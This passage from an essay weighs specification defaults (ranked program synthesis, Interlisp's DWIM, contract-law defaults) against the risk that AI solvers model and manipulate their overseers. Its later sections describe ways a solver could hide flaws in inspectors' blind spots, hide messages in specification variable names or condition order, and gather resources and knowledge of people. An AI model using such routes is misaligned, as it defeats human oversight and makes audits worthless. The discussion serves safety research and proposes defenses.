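where *r*(*u*) depends only on the example and *c*(*w*) only on the program. Two programs that fit the same example share the factor *r*(*u*), so *c*(*w*) alone decides which comes first. Further rounds of reasoning about the other party only add more factors of the same two kinds, so the result holds at any depth. The weights may change from one depth to the next, but a fixed ranking exists at each.

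With one example, the ranked solver gives the same answers as one that reasons about its user, so the two can't be told apart by their answers. Prior knowledge about what people want also fits into the proof, as one more factor for each program. A designer who knew that hardly anyone wants the fourth pattern could lower its weight further, and nobody could tell from the order alone where the weight came from. In this example, however, an auditor could check by recomputing the weights from the table of matches.

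### Why several examples can spoil it

When a user gives examples one after another, each example rules out some programs, and the listener recalculates the weights of the rest. The preference between two programs can then depend on which example came first. The smallest cycle is two programs that swap places in this way. Suppose a library has four programs, P, Q, R and S, and there are four possible examples.

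| Example | Programs that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | P, Q, S |
| 3 | P, R |
| 4 | Q, S |

After example 1, only P, Q and R remain. A user who wanted Q could single it out with example 4, which fits neither P nor R. A user who wanted P has no such example, because example 3 also fits R. If the user gives example 2 next, the listener takes this as evidence against Q and assigns probabilities of 0.58 to P and 0.42 to Q. If the user gives the same two examples in the opposite order, these probabilities swap. A fixed ranking must put either P or Q first, so it disagrees with the listener in one of the two cases.

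Because of such cycles, Pu and colleagues' overall ranking is only an approximation when users give several examples. The researchers leave it to future work to predict from the table of matches how many cycles a library will produce.

### Results with simulated and human users

Their test with people used 3,500 regular expressions, too many for the exact listener to respond at a usable speed. Eight participants each tried to communicate four patterns, once to a literal solver and once to the ranked one. They saw the solver's best guess after every example and could give up at any time. They succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (93.75%) with the ranked solver and 21 of 32 (65.63%) with the literal one. The ranked solver also needed fewer examples. All participants came from the researchers' own institution, and most had several years of experience with regular expressions, so the result may not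 hold for people who choose examples less skilfully.

For a comparison with the exact listener, Pu and colleagues replayed examples that people had given in two earlier studies, where the exact listener was practical to run. One study used 350 regular expressions, and the other used 17,976 patterns of coloured animals on a grid. In each study, some people had given their examples to a literal solver and others to the exact listener. The table shows how often each solver found the right program from these examples.

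| Library | People originally talked to | Literal solver | Ranking by swaps | Ranking by neural scores | Exact listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Literal solver | 64% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Animals | Exact listener | 15% | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Regular expressions | Literal solver | 28% | 82% | 35% | 88% |
| Regular expressions | Exact listener | 13% | 68% | 28% | 82% |

In each library, one of the two rankings performed nearly as well as the exact listener and ran over 100 times faster. In a replay of examples that people had given to the exact listener, the better ranking recovered 94% of that listener's advantage over the literal solver for animals and 80% for regular expressions. The other ranking did much worse, so a designer has to test which one suits a library. Because the examples were replayed, people couldn't adapt them to the new solver.

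Pu and colleagues suggest an explanation in the 2023 version for the literal solver's low scores in the second and fourth rows. People who talked to a literal solver had to give examples that excluded nearly everything else, so any ranking would do fairly well. People who talked to the exact listener could rely on its preferences and say less, so their examples worked badly with a solver that didn't share those preferences. A default therefore helps most when authors know it and write with it in mind, but changing it also hurts those authors most.

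The rankings came from the table of which examples fit which programs and from the assumption that users choose informative examples, without any human data, although people did choose the library. Other program-writing systems rank candidates using scoring rules that their designers write by hand, for example to penalise programs that use constants, or by training on code that people have written. These rankings contain one general assumption about users and don't adapt to the individual. They help predict which program a user means by an example, but not whether she would approve a bad design or notice a hidden flaw.

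Pu and colleagues also suggest that people may rely on rankings of this kind, distilled from slower reasoning over time. If so, a linguistic custom is also a default rule that began as reasoning about speakers, and a solver can learn the custom without repeating that reasoning.

### DWIM and its designer's typing mistakes

Programmers complained about a default rule tuned to one person's habits long before anyone distilled a listener. Interlisp, a Lisp programming environment, included an error corrector called DWIM, for "do what I mean", which Teitelman introduced in 1970. In *History of Interlisp*, he recalls getting the idea while using a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled letters. He realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder could have seen what he meant to type without knowing what his program was for.

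The spelling corrector described in the Interlisp-D Reference Manual's chapter *DWIM* counts the disagreements between a mistyped word and a known word and divides by the length of the longer one. CONX differs from CONS in one of four letters, so they agree by 75%, which is above the usual threshold of 70%. Doubled letters and, in most cases, swapped neighbours don't count as disagreements. If two known words are equally close, as CONS and COND are to CONZ, the corrector chooses neither. In its cautious mode, DWIM prompts the user before changing a program. In its trusting mode, it makes most corrections immediately and reports them.

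The rule thus needed no knowledge of the program's purpose, but it did contain knowledge of how people mistype. According to Gabriel and Steele, in *Evolution of Lisp*, critics often remarked, "rightly or wrongly", that DWIM seemed tuned to Teitelman's own mistakes, and joked that the name meant "Do What Teitelman Means". Many of these critics preferred a rival version of Lisp. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, goes further in its entry *DWIM*. It describes the corrector as somewhat idiosyncratic to Teitelman's style and often destructive when other people made different kinds of mistakes. Some of those people called it "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". The Interlisp-D Reference Manual claims instead that, in experience with many users, DWIM almost never made a wrong correction. The complaint shows what can go wrong, but none of these accounts includes an error rate.

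If the complaint was fair, the rule did contain a hidden model of a person, but it modeled Teitelman, who designed the corrector, rather than the people whose programs it changed. A designer who relies on introspection can build their own habits into a default without noticing. This makes the rule inaccurate for everyone else, but it gives the solver no way to deceive them.

Unlike the ranking, DWIM adapted to individual users. It kept lists of words that the current user had typed or defined, and it moved corrected words to the front. A separate setting for fast typists made it more tolerant of swapped letters. The lists helped DWIM predict which word a user meant, but they held no information about how that user would judge a finished program. A rule can therefore adapt to its user while holding very little information that would help anyone manipulate her.

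### Two kinds of default in contract law

Courts have filled gaps for much longer than programs have. In a 1989 article on incomplete contracts, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two kinds of default. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen, so most of them can leave it in place. A penalty default is a term at least one party would not want, meant to make that party speak up.

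American sales law contains both kinds of default rule. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it open, but will generally refuse to enforce a contract that states no quantity. The parties can easily state the quantity, while a court would struggle to determine it afterwards, so the law gives them a reason to put it in the contract.

When a specification doesn't mention repeated numbers, a solver that keeps them follows a majoritarian default, and its designer needs to know what most authors want. Refusing to solve the task is a penalty default, which requires knowing only that the readings differ.

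Suppose, as before, that a question takes the author one minute to answer and a wrong program loses her 100 minutes. If 0.5% of authors want repeats dropped, a default that keeps them loses half a minute per author on average, while refusing loses one minute. If 40% want them dropped, the default loses 40 minutes per author, and refusing still loses one. A designer needs to know the percentage to pick the rule that loses less time, but can predict roughly how much time refusing will lose without it, provided that authors answer correctly. Refusing therefore requires less knowledge of authors, but it still requires some, because somebody has to list the readings that matter.

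Penalty defaults don't always make people disclose information. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier hadn't known that the mill depended on the shaft. The ruling gives later millers a reason to disclose what a delay would cost them. But some may stay silent because a carrier who knows the risk will charge more.

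People who write formal specifications seldom have such a motive for silence. More often they don't know that they have left anything out. The person who wrote the sorting task forgot a condition, and a bare refusal would not tell her which one. She also needs to see the competing outputs, whereas a court enforcing a penalty default doesn't have to provide that kind of information.

### Incomplete contracts and AI

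In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's stated objective to a contract between a principal and an agent. Contracts between people usually don't cover every situation, and perhaps never can. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which summarises this argument, calls the ideal a complete contingent contract and notes that attempts to write one end up complex and strange.

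People can use incomplete contracts because an outside structure, such as law, supplies what the text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can replicate the human thinking connecting a contract with this structure. Their proposal favours the critics. A designer of human-blind AI can't follow it, since replicating that thinking would require a substantial model of people.

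A designer could instead use default rules, as contract law does, but without a judge. This works less well than the comparison suggests, because legal defaults come with people who decide whether a case falls under a rule and who can change the rule when it works badly. A human-blind solver needs people outside it to read its refusals and revise its defaults.

### Where fixed rules fail

Authors with unusual wishes do badly under any fixed preference. In the example with four strings, a user who wants the broadest pattern but carelessly gives 001 always gets the third pattern from the ranked solver. A literal solver that picked at random among the matches would give her the right one a third of the time. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot had the same weakness when people weren't trying to teach. The user can still get the pattern she wants by adding 00, because the ranking only orders programs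 that match the examples. A default that overrides the text is harder to escape. Medley for the Novice's *Medley Forgiveness*, a beginners' guide to DWIM, warns that DWIM may treat an unrecognised name such as MY-FUNCTION as an instruction to subtract FUNCTION from MY.

A new field can make a good rule wrong without changing anything the rule mentions. In the library with programs P, Q, R and S, P and Q have equal weights after a single example. If the designer adds a fifth program that fits only example 3, that example becomes less useful for identifying P, and P's weight rises above Q's. A ranking computed for the old library would still treat P and Q as equal. The designer can compute a new ranking without studying people, but can't update a rule that encodes what most authors want in the same way, because nobody yet knows what most authors want in a new field. Refusing suits this situation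 better, since its drawbacks don't depend on guessing what most authors want.

Established conventions also change. DWIM treated a stray 8 as a missed left parenthesis because the two shared a key on the Model 33 teletype. Gabriel and Steele report that its developers had to update DWIM when keyboards with the parenthesis above the 9 became common. The table of definitions that would have helped Aletheia with the Erdős problems would need similar updates, and a solver with only the table could not detect outdated entries.

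People can make such changes by hand, or the solver can update its own rule from the corrections it receives. Updating automatically is quicker, but it gradually adds information about authors that no designer has reviewed. A designer can limit this by capping what the solver stores. By default, DWIM's spelling lists each held at most 30 or 60 temporary words and dropped the oldest when full. Words that the user had misspelled and DWIM had corrected could move to a permanent section, which had no such limit.

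## How much knowledge of the author is dangerous

Limiting what a solver stores about people is useful only if the limit is below the amount that would do harm. Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed that amount in a conversation published in 2021, two years after the essay on human models. They agreed that a system with a model of people is better able to manipulate them. They disagreed about whether overseers could detect the manipulation, and therefore about how much effort should go into building capable systems without such models.

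### Modelling people and manipulating them

The 2019 essay calls modelling close to manipulation because a small change in a system's design could turn one into the other. By 2021 Garrabrant had come to think that a different kind of closeness was the stronger reason for caution. Two kinds of thinking are close in this sense if overseers who look inside the system can't tell them apart.

Suppose a solver is designing a transit system and works out that officials will look first at the average journey time. It could use the same insight to present an honest design clearly or to hide a terrible route behind a good average. Garrabrant thought 20 years of hard work might produce tools that can distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he saw no hope of tools that could distinguish manipulating people from modelling them for a legitimate purpose. Overseers who forbid all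 thinking about people can treat any sign of it as a warning, while those who allow some have to tell legitimate modelling from manipulation.

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about the tools. Overseers could, for example, look inside a network for concepts linked to deception, or check what the system would have done in other situations. Neither man cited experiments that would settle the matter.

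Garrabrant also accepted that avoiding human models has its own risk. If people don't show a system how to reason, its reasoning has to develop through training by something like evolution, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. He thought the two risks were too different to rank, and wanted more work on the neglected one.

### A matter of degree

Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. He thought the rating depends mainly on the system's task. A system that writes advertisements needs a detailed model of customers no matter how its developers train it, while a system that does physics needs to know very little about people.

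The kind of feedback used in training still makes some difference to how much a system learns about people. Developers can give feedback on results, such as whether a bridge carries its load in a simulation, and this need not contain any information about people. They can also give feedback on the process, meaning the steps the system took to reach its result. Garrabrant argued that overseeing the process brings in information about the overseers even when the task has nothing to do with people. Shah had begun with a stronger claim about the task, but he accepted this point for systems that do physics. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people in such a system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but increase it by only 1% in a marketing system.

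These guesses are compatible with process feedback adding about the same amount of new information to both systems. If the physics system starts with 100 units of human information and the marketing system with 100,000, feedback adds 900 units to the first and 1,000 to the second. But those 900 units could be most of what the physics system knows about people.

A solver of proof tasks can learn from results alone, because Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of anyone's taste. A developer who also rewards elegant steps or readable arguments teaches the solver something about mathematicians. But without these rewards, nobody guides the solver's reasoning, which is the risk Garrabrant conceded.

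Neither Garrabrant nor Donald Hobson, a member of the audience, had a good way to measure human information. The essay uses the mutual information between a system's outputs and human judgement, but Hobson objected that this counts too much as human information. Engineers tend to approve sound bridges, so even the designs of a system that knows only physics carry information about engineers' judgement. Hobson suggested counting only the information that physics and other background facts don't already explain. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong measure and thought that the right concept might not exist yet.

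The earlier transit example gives a rough substitute. When the solver has no model of the engineers in that example, they approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. If a solver gets more than 20% of its bad designs approved, and those designs are no better than other bad ones, it is probably benefiting from information about the engineers.

### Four kinds of author knowledge

The table applies this test to four kinds of knowledge. The grades come from reasoning about examples, not from experiments.

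| What the solver knows | Effect on independent audits | Use in manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Notation conventions | Almost none | Almost none |
| Common omissions | Serious if the inspectors overlook the same things | Shows where to hide a flaw |
| One author's goals | Small if she states them, larger if the solver infers them from her approvals | Shows what to offer or threaten |
| A psychology that predicts reactions | Can make approval worthless | Direct |

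**Notation conventions** help a solver identify the question, as a table of definitions would have helped Aletheia with "convolution", but do little to help it get a bad answer accepted. There is a small exception for answers in prose: a solver that knows most readers take "density" to mean exact density could prove a result for upper density and let them assume it had proved more. This trick fails where a program compares the definitions, as Comparator does for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Designers can therefore give a solver as many conventions as they like.

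**Common omissions** are more dangerous. Suppose a solver knows that engineers and inspectors both overlook repeated heating, and its training rewarded it for winning approval. It saves weight where nobody will test, so the inspectors approve 60% of its bad designs. If half its designs are good, the probability that an approved design is good drops from 82% to 60%.

The danger depends largely on who else has the same knowledge, and a long list of omissions that everyone can read is safer than a short one known only to the solver. If designers gave the solver a written list, they can give it to the inspectors too. The inspectors will then test for repeated heating, and the solver will have gained no advantage. But a solver that has worked out the omissions for itself may know about blind spots that the inspectors don't.

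**One author's goals** matter when no convention or list covers a gap in the task. The head of a transit project may want frequent buses in poor outer districts even if average journeys get longer. Knowing this alone doesn't help a solver get a bad design past her inspection. If she states the goal as a condition, such as a bus every ten minutes in every district, she can check whether a design meets it. If the solver infers the goal from designs she has approved, it also learns how she judges designs, including what she fails to notice. Knowing her goals is also useful for making her offers or threats, though a solver that can only return a design has little opportunity to do either.

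A model of the author's psychology that predicts her reactions lets a solver adjust every design until she approves it, so her approval no longer counts as evidence. Such a model adds little to gap-filling, though. The solver needs to know which answer the author would accept as doing the task, but the model predicts which answer she will approve after a short look. If the two answers are the same, knowing her goals is enough, and if they differ, relying on the model gives the wrong one. For formal tasks, the most dangerous kind of knowledge about the author is therefore also the least necessary. This considerably weakens the second horn of the dilemma for sorting and theorem proving, but weakens it less for transit systems, where a solver may need to know a great deal about what many people want.

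The grades treat each kind of knowledge as separate, but a capable solver might combine conventions, omissions and goals into a reasonably accurate picture of how its inspectors think. It might also reason about people without any facts about them. Someone in the audience asked about decision theory, the general study of rational choice. A solver that understands agents in general could conclude that some agent is running it and try to influence that agent. Garrabrant found this less frightening than a model of humans, but still frightening, and Shah would also have forbidden such reasoning in a system whose safety depends on not modelling people. The synthesis tools that plan around a moving obstacle do reason about another agent, but only inside a maze that contains nothing else.

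### Splitting the work between two systems

One way to keep the dangerous knowledge away from the strongest solver is to use two systems. An outer system with knowledge of people talks to the author and writes the specification. A second system, with more search power but no knowledge of people, then solves the specified task. Drexler's chat-and-sketch-bot and engineering specialists divide the work roughly this way. The solver would have no information about whom it had to fool, and the outer system would produce only a short formal text.

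Information crosses between the parties at five points.

1. The author explains what she wants. The outer system learns her goals and probably something about her reactions.
2. The outer system writes a specification and shows it to her for approval.
3. The specification goes to the solver, along with any facts about people that it contains.
4. The answer comes back, perhaps with an explanation by the outer system.
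5. If she rejects the answer, the outer system adds a condition and the solver tries again.

Some of these crossings are fairly easy to guard. At the third, a faulty outer system could hide unneeded information in the specification. Ten eight-letter variable names can spell out an 80-letter message, and the order of ten conditions can carry another 22 bits, since there are about 3.6 million possible orders. A simple program can replace the names with *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ and put the conditions in a standard order. At the fourth crossing, inspectors can look at the answer and test results directly, without the outer system's account of them. At the fifth, the solver can restart from a fixed state so it doesn't build up a record of what the author noticed and what she missed.

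The second crossing is the hardest to guard. The outer system may make mistakes, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when it wrote wrong specifications for problems it could mostly solve. A strong solver will tend to find the resulting gaps. A faulty outer system could also deliberately leave a gap that the author is likely to overlook. The solver would then exploit the gap without knowing anything about her, and the two systems together would have done what designers feared a single system would do.

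The arrangement therefore breaks a condition in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*, which says that humans alone, or systems that do not model humans, must turn useful goals into well-specified tasks. If the translator models the author, her approval of the specification is no longer an independent audit. The audit of the final answer may still be independent, but it tests an answer to a question the translator chose.

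The outer system also can't stay simple while the solver improves. A stronger search finds smaller gaps in the specification, so the specification has to become more exact, and writing it takes more knowledge of what people want and what they forget to state.

Defenders of the split can point out that a specification is much easier to examine than a finished design. A third program, with no model of people, could search for distinguishing inputs and ask the author about them. The outer system would have no influence over which ones she saw. This would catch many but not all gaps.

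### A translation made by people

Kumar and Garrabrant's condition allows people to do the translation themselves, and a recent case in mathematics shows how well this can work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project within Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. The project included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude.

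The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. That left the usual question of whether the theorem was the right one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the statement in Mathlib.

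Claude had presumably learned a lot about mathematicians, but it had little use for that knowledge here. People had fixed the question beforehand, and a program checked the answer. To cheat, a solver would have had to find a bug in the checker, which takes knowledge of software, not people. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

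This suggests that the danger of knowing about the author depends on how much the audit relies on human judgement. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians had studied it for over 160 years and could state it in standard terms, whereas there is no agreed formal statement of what a city wants from its buses.

### What the task gives away

A solver can learn something about people even from a specification they wrote. A transit specification might require doors 80 centimetres wide, steps no higher than 17 centimetres and few trains between midnight and five. A solver could infer from this roughly how large passengers are, how they move and when they sleep. Kumar and Garrabrant add that abstract puzzles carry traces of their makers, especially if the makers tuned them to encode some human problem.

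Keeping facts out of a solver's training doesn't prevent it from using those facts when they appear in its task. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on these when they could read the relevant abstract. A human-blind solver with similar abilities could presumably use facts about its inspectors if its specification described them.

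A thousand tasks from the same company could reveal its products, its standards and the conditions it usually adds after a failure, even though a single task may reveal little. Restarting the solver for each task limits it to one specification at a time. Designers can also state requirements in physical terms, for example by giving the load on each seat without saying that a person sits there. The numbers would still come from human bodies, but that would be harder to infer.

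### Removing knowledge from training data

The systems behind the most impressive recent results in formal mathematics are far from human-blind. Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which did best on *FrontierMath Erdős*, are general language models trained on human writing. Neither result tested general models against specialised provers, but both show that the leading capabilities are now in general models. Anthropic describes an earlier occasion when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result, offered to write a paper about it, and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. That recommendation was good advice and showed that Claude had learned how mathematicians decide what to believe.

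Designers who want a model to be capable but ignorant of certain subjects could try filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments).

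Filtering out individual tokens can work better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They trained a small classifier to recognise medical tokens and hid those tokens during training. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

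The filtered models could still recognise medical text. After further training to refuse medical questions, models filtered by removing medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. A solver without knowledge of people might similarly learn to refuse tasks about them. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so such a solver might be unable to tell harmless questions about people from dangerous ones.

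In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters. The last column assumes 5,000 tokens per article.

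| Method | Medical tokens needed | Equivalent in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 20 |
| Removing documents, then scrambling medical knowledge after training | 0.15 million | 30 |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million | 46 |
| Removing documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 million | 418 |

Suppression multiplied the required text by about 20, and its advantage grew with model size. It barely affected the model's predictions of general text, although it did more harm to predictions of biology text. The result in the first row looks much worse than the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts.

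All three studies removed biology or medicine, which is much easier to separate from other subjects than knowledge of people is. A classifier can recognise a paper on viruses, whereas almost any text reveals something about the person who wrote it. Small traces can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

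O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, designers could probably filter out biographies of particular authors and much of the literature on persuasion. A general sense of how people react would be harder to remove, because a model can learn it from ordinary writing. Filtering may therefore reduce a solver's knowledge of psychology, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to remove all of that knowledge.

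### Training without human text

A surer way to keep people out of the training data is to use no human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds that a program generates. Garrabrant noted that a program can learn Go by playing against itself, and thought something similar might work for parts of mathematics. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that machines can do some superhuman science without modelling people.

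The tools for reactive synthesis are also human-blind in this sense, since they search for a controller directly and learn nothing from text. The ranking of regular expressions is human-blind too, apart from its one assumption about how users choose examples. These systems show that human-blind solvers can be useful, but each handles one narrow kind of problem.

Go suits this kind of training because its rules are complete and every game produces a clear result. Lean has the same advantages once someone has stated a theorem, but it doesn't show which theorems are worth attempting or which concepts would help. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a comparable result in an easier setting. A solver without human text would have had to rediscover that idea,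 unless people first translated it into a formal library. But a library of human definitions and theorems would also reveal what mathematicians find interesting.

Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, mainly because learning from people is so much easier. He thought a plan that relies on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one that avoids human models. Garrabrant also thought his own approach was unlikely to succeed, but he was pessimistic enough about the alternatives to want people to try it.

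They also discussed whether a system would stay ignorant of people. Shah thought a science system without human models would be the safer choice while it was only somewhat more capable than people, but he was far more worried about such a system if developers kept making it more capable. If it had its own goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them quickly while its overseers still relied on its ignorance. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on human-blind systems forever.
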